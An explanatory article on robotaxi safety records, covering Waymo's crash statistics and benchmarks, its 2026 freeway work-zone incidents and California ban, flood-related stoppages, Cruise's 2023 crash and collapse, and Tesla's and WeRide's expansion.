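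*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the figure of 13 "operating areas", which probably leaves out Denver and Las Vegas. Waymo had opened the other 13 to everyone by mid-October, but it was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas and had not announced a full opening in Denver.

Waymo's own count of cities is only a rough guide to where it operates. The 14 cities it counted on September 1 appear to include San Antonio, where it had not yet resumed carrying passengers after a flood in April. A city on the list is one where Waymo serves some part of the city, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) points out, and the whole San Francisco Bay Area counts as one city.

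### The crash record, city by city

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Both figures include crashes regardless of fault. The estimated reduction in injury crashes was 93% for those involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

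Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, the human total would be about 1,026 and Waymo's about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles.

A bad result in a newer city could be missed in a combined figure, because most of the miles come from older ones. Atlanta supplied only 5.4 million of the 220 million miles in an earlier analysis, which ran to the end of March. For Atlanta alone, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, both statistically significant differences. In San Francisco, the rates given earlier mean 89% fewer injury crashes. The injury result therefore holds in at least two cities whose streets are quite unlike those of suburban Phoenix.

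The Atlanta data are too limited to show whether Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over the same distance, and Waymo had none. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30). The analysis also excludes ten of Waymo's 15 markets, including snowy Denver.

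Death rates are harder still to judge. Waymo's 270 million miles would almost be enough to show that its death rate is no higher than the national one if no one had died in a crash involving its cars. But in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault must count the crash, so Waymo would need about 430 million miles.

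A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates with human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent than the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The first interval is much wider because serious crashes are rare. Its lower end would still be a large improvement, but less than half the headline figure. The data stop ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so they provide little evidence about freeway driving.

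### A fairer human benchmark

Robotaxis and human drivers often divide their driving differently between the parts of a county, which affects comparisons of their crash rates. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If the robotaxis do 60% of their driving downtown, the human rate for the same mix of streets would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. Robotaxis with one injury crash per million miles would look 64% safer compared with the overall human rate and 77% safer compared with the adjusted rate.

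Waymo's researchers make this adjustment by dividing a county into small cells, calculating a human crash rate for each and weighting it by Waymo's mileage there. In a study of more than 20 million driverless miles, the adjustment changed the human benchmarks by amounts that varied with crash severity.

| County | Adjusted benchmark compared with the county average |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10% to 47% higher |
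| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 12% to 20% higher |
| Los Angeles | 7% lower to 34% higher |

Adjusting for the time of day was possible only in San Francisco, where it changed the benchmark by between -2% and +16%. The method mostly helps Waymo because it usually raises the human benchmark, but the reasoning is sound, and the same method would lower the benchmark for a company that kept to quiet streets.

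Weather remains a gap in the comparison. If a company takes its cars off the road during the worst storms, the benchmark still includes human drivers' crashes in those storms. Closing for a few days a year would hardly change an 82% reduction, but the effect could be larger in a city where the service closes often.

Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's post that the consistency of the results across locations supports the conclusions. That seems right for injury crashes on ordinary streets, but freeways have turned out to be different.

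### Freeway rides and the construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, starting with Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Freeways make long trips practical, since 12 miles take 12 minutes at 60 mph but 29 minutes at 25 mph. A freeway normally has no pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic, which removes much of the difficulty of predicting what other road users will do. But roadworks put people on foot beside cars that need about 99 metres to stop.

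| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| May 18, 2026 | Waymo cars drive into active construction zones |
| May 21 | Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars |
| July 29 | Freeway rides begin to return |
| November 5 | Three Waymo cars enter a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A Waymo car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
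| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 17 | The ban becomes public; Waymo says it has restricted freeway rides in other states too |

Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Recalls of this kind are mainly software updates, and this one changed how the cars recognise these zones and choose routes (KSTE, *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix*, 2026). The cars had been off freeways for about ten weeks when Holt (2026) reported the restart in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The Burlingame incident came 99 days later.

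In the second November incident, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

The DMV said Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective work that followed the May 18 incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

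Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incident, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Beyond its two Californian markets, it also restricted freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin to "evaluate our performance", as it told Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

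Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV gave no timetable, and neither it nor Waymo had announced a change by early December.

### Was a closed lane outside the ODD?

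A closed lane is outside the area where the car may drive, but lane closures are an ordinary part of freeway driving. Waymo's permit covered freeways at all speeds, so the cars were inside their ODD as they approached the closure and should have recognised where the open road ended. The traffic break is a clearer case of a car handling a situation inside its ODD badly, since nothing about the road itself put the car outside it.

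The three cars that entered the same closure also show how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. If the first car doesn't detect its error, it can't warn the cars behind it.

The problem was probably too rare to find before launch. If Waymo's fleet averaged three million miles a week between November and May and drove a tenth of them on freeways, both of which are guesses, it covered about eight million freeway miles. A dozen incursions would then be one every 670,000 miles. At that rate, a company that drove only the 25,000 miles California now requires for a larger ODD would have about a 4% chance of seeing one.

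A ban might make people less safe, because some passengers will instead take human-driven cars on the same freeways, and Waymo's crash record is much better than that of human drivers. But Waymo's published record comes largely from ordinary streets. Road workers depend on drivers staying out of closed lanes, so a car entering one is a warning even if nobody is hurt, particularly when it happens after the fix. A direct comparison would require the rate at which human drivers enter closures per mile of freeway, which neither the DMV nor Waymo included in its statement.

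### Flooded streets

In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded street in San Antonio, and the water swept it away. Waymo had served the city for less than two months, and it suspended service there for five months, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

In May, another car got stuck after heavy rain in Atlanta. Waymo paused service there, and in Dallas and Houston because of forecasts, Quartz (2026) reported. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* adds Austin. The fifth city was presumably San Antonio, where service was still paused.

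CultureMap San Antonio also says Waymo pulled all 3,791 of its cars. This is probably a misunderstanding of a recall, because Quartz reported at the time that street service was continuing in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

Before reopening in San Antonio, Waymo made its weather alerts respond faster and updated the software to detect floodwater and route around it. The Bay Area storm of November 18 tested those changes. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and cut the number of cars on the road in advance. Even so, one car blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets in San Francisco and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo stopped the service at about 11 am and had not resumed it by 3 pm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

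Five days later, Waymo stopped the service at 4 am on Monday, November 23, ahead of forecast severe rain and king tides, the highest tides of the year. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel and that Mayor Daniel Lurie thanked the company for its decision.

Waymo's Californian permit allows driving in all rain, so the rain on November 18 was inside the ODD, but a street under deep water is presumably outside any sensible one. The cars had to detect where the flooding made a street unsafe, and at least two of them failed. On November 23, the cars didn't have to do this because managers had already paused service based on the forecast. In practice, Waymo's ODD is narrower than the one on its permit, and people set part of its limit by watching the weather.

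Closing early for a forecast flood that never comes does less harm than missing a real one, which can leave a car blocking a junction or lose the car altogether. Early closures still lose the company fares and make the service less useful to people who have to get to work in a storm.

### Did the system fail to transfer?

Waymo's software seems to have had the same weakness everywhere and to have shown it sooner in rainier places. San Antonio looks most like a failure to carry experience over from one city to another, since Waymo had only just arrived and its early experience came from a much drier city. But cars later got stuck in San Francisco too, where Waymo had carried riders since 2022. Telling the two explanations apart would require a count of stuck cars per hour of heavy rain in each city.

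The freeway incidents don't fit the idea of a difficult new city either, since the November ones happened in the Bay Area, near Waymo's headquarters. Waymo had extended its ODD to a new type of road, and years of good results on surface streets gave it little evidence of how its cars would handle closures at 65 mph.

### Cruise: a crash, a cover-up dispute and a closed chequebook

Cruise expanded quickly in 2023, and by October it was carrying passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Houston and testing in several other cities. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

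The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started pulling over to get out of traffic. Pulling over is usually a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further injury. The technical failure was serious, but it happened in the city where Cruise had done most of its development, so it was not a failure to transfer to a new city.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it said the company had withheld the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this but stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Vogt resigned as chief executive in November. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

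The technical fault started the crisis, but Cruise lost its permits because of how it handled the crisis. It later returned to some cities with people at the wheel. In December 2024, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. That decision ended the company. These events don't show whether Cruise's software would have worked well in Houston.

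In 2026, California imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo, removing freeways from the company's ODD but letting the rest of the service continue. This was one of the options in the state's April rules.

### Tesla and WeRide

Some of the zones in Tesla's eight cities are large. Its Houston zone covered about 250 square miles by late October 2026, as much as Waymo was adding that week across five areas, according to Lambert. Nevada has approved up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis and up to 1,000 Waymo robotaxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, according to 商傳媒. Tesla's entire fleet numbered only about 1,300 in December by a crowd-sourced count, so the legal limit in Clark County is not restricting its fleet there.

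The safety of Tesla's system in new areas is much harder to judge. If all of its 10 million reported miles were driverless, they would be enough for a rough comparison with human drivers, who would have about eight injury crashes over that distance at the national rate. Judging how well the cars drive in each city would require a crash rate for that city, because a larger geofence shows only that the company is willing to send cars there.

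Chinese companies have also taken their systems abroad. WeRide, based in Guangzhou, began carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi with safety operators in late 2021. Much of its early service was on Yas Island, a district of hotels and theme parks. In November 2025 it began paid driverless rides there through Uber's app.

That took about four years, as long as Waymo needed in Phoenix, even though WeRide already had experience in Chinese cities. Some of the delay was legal, so the four years don't measure how long the software took to adapt. The United Arab Emirates didn't issue its first national licence for self-driving vehicles until July 2023, when it gave one to WeRide, and the company still needed a separate permit to remove the safety operators.
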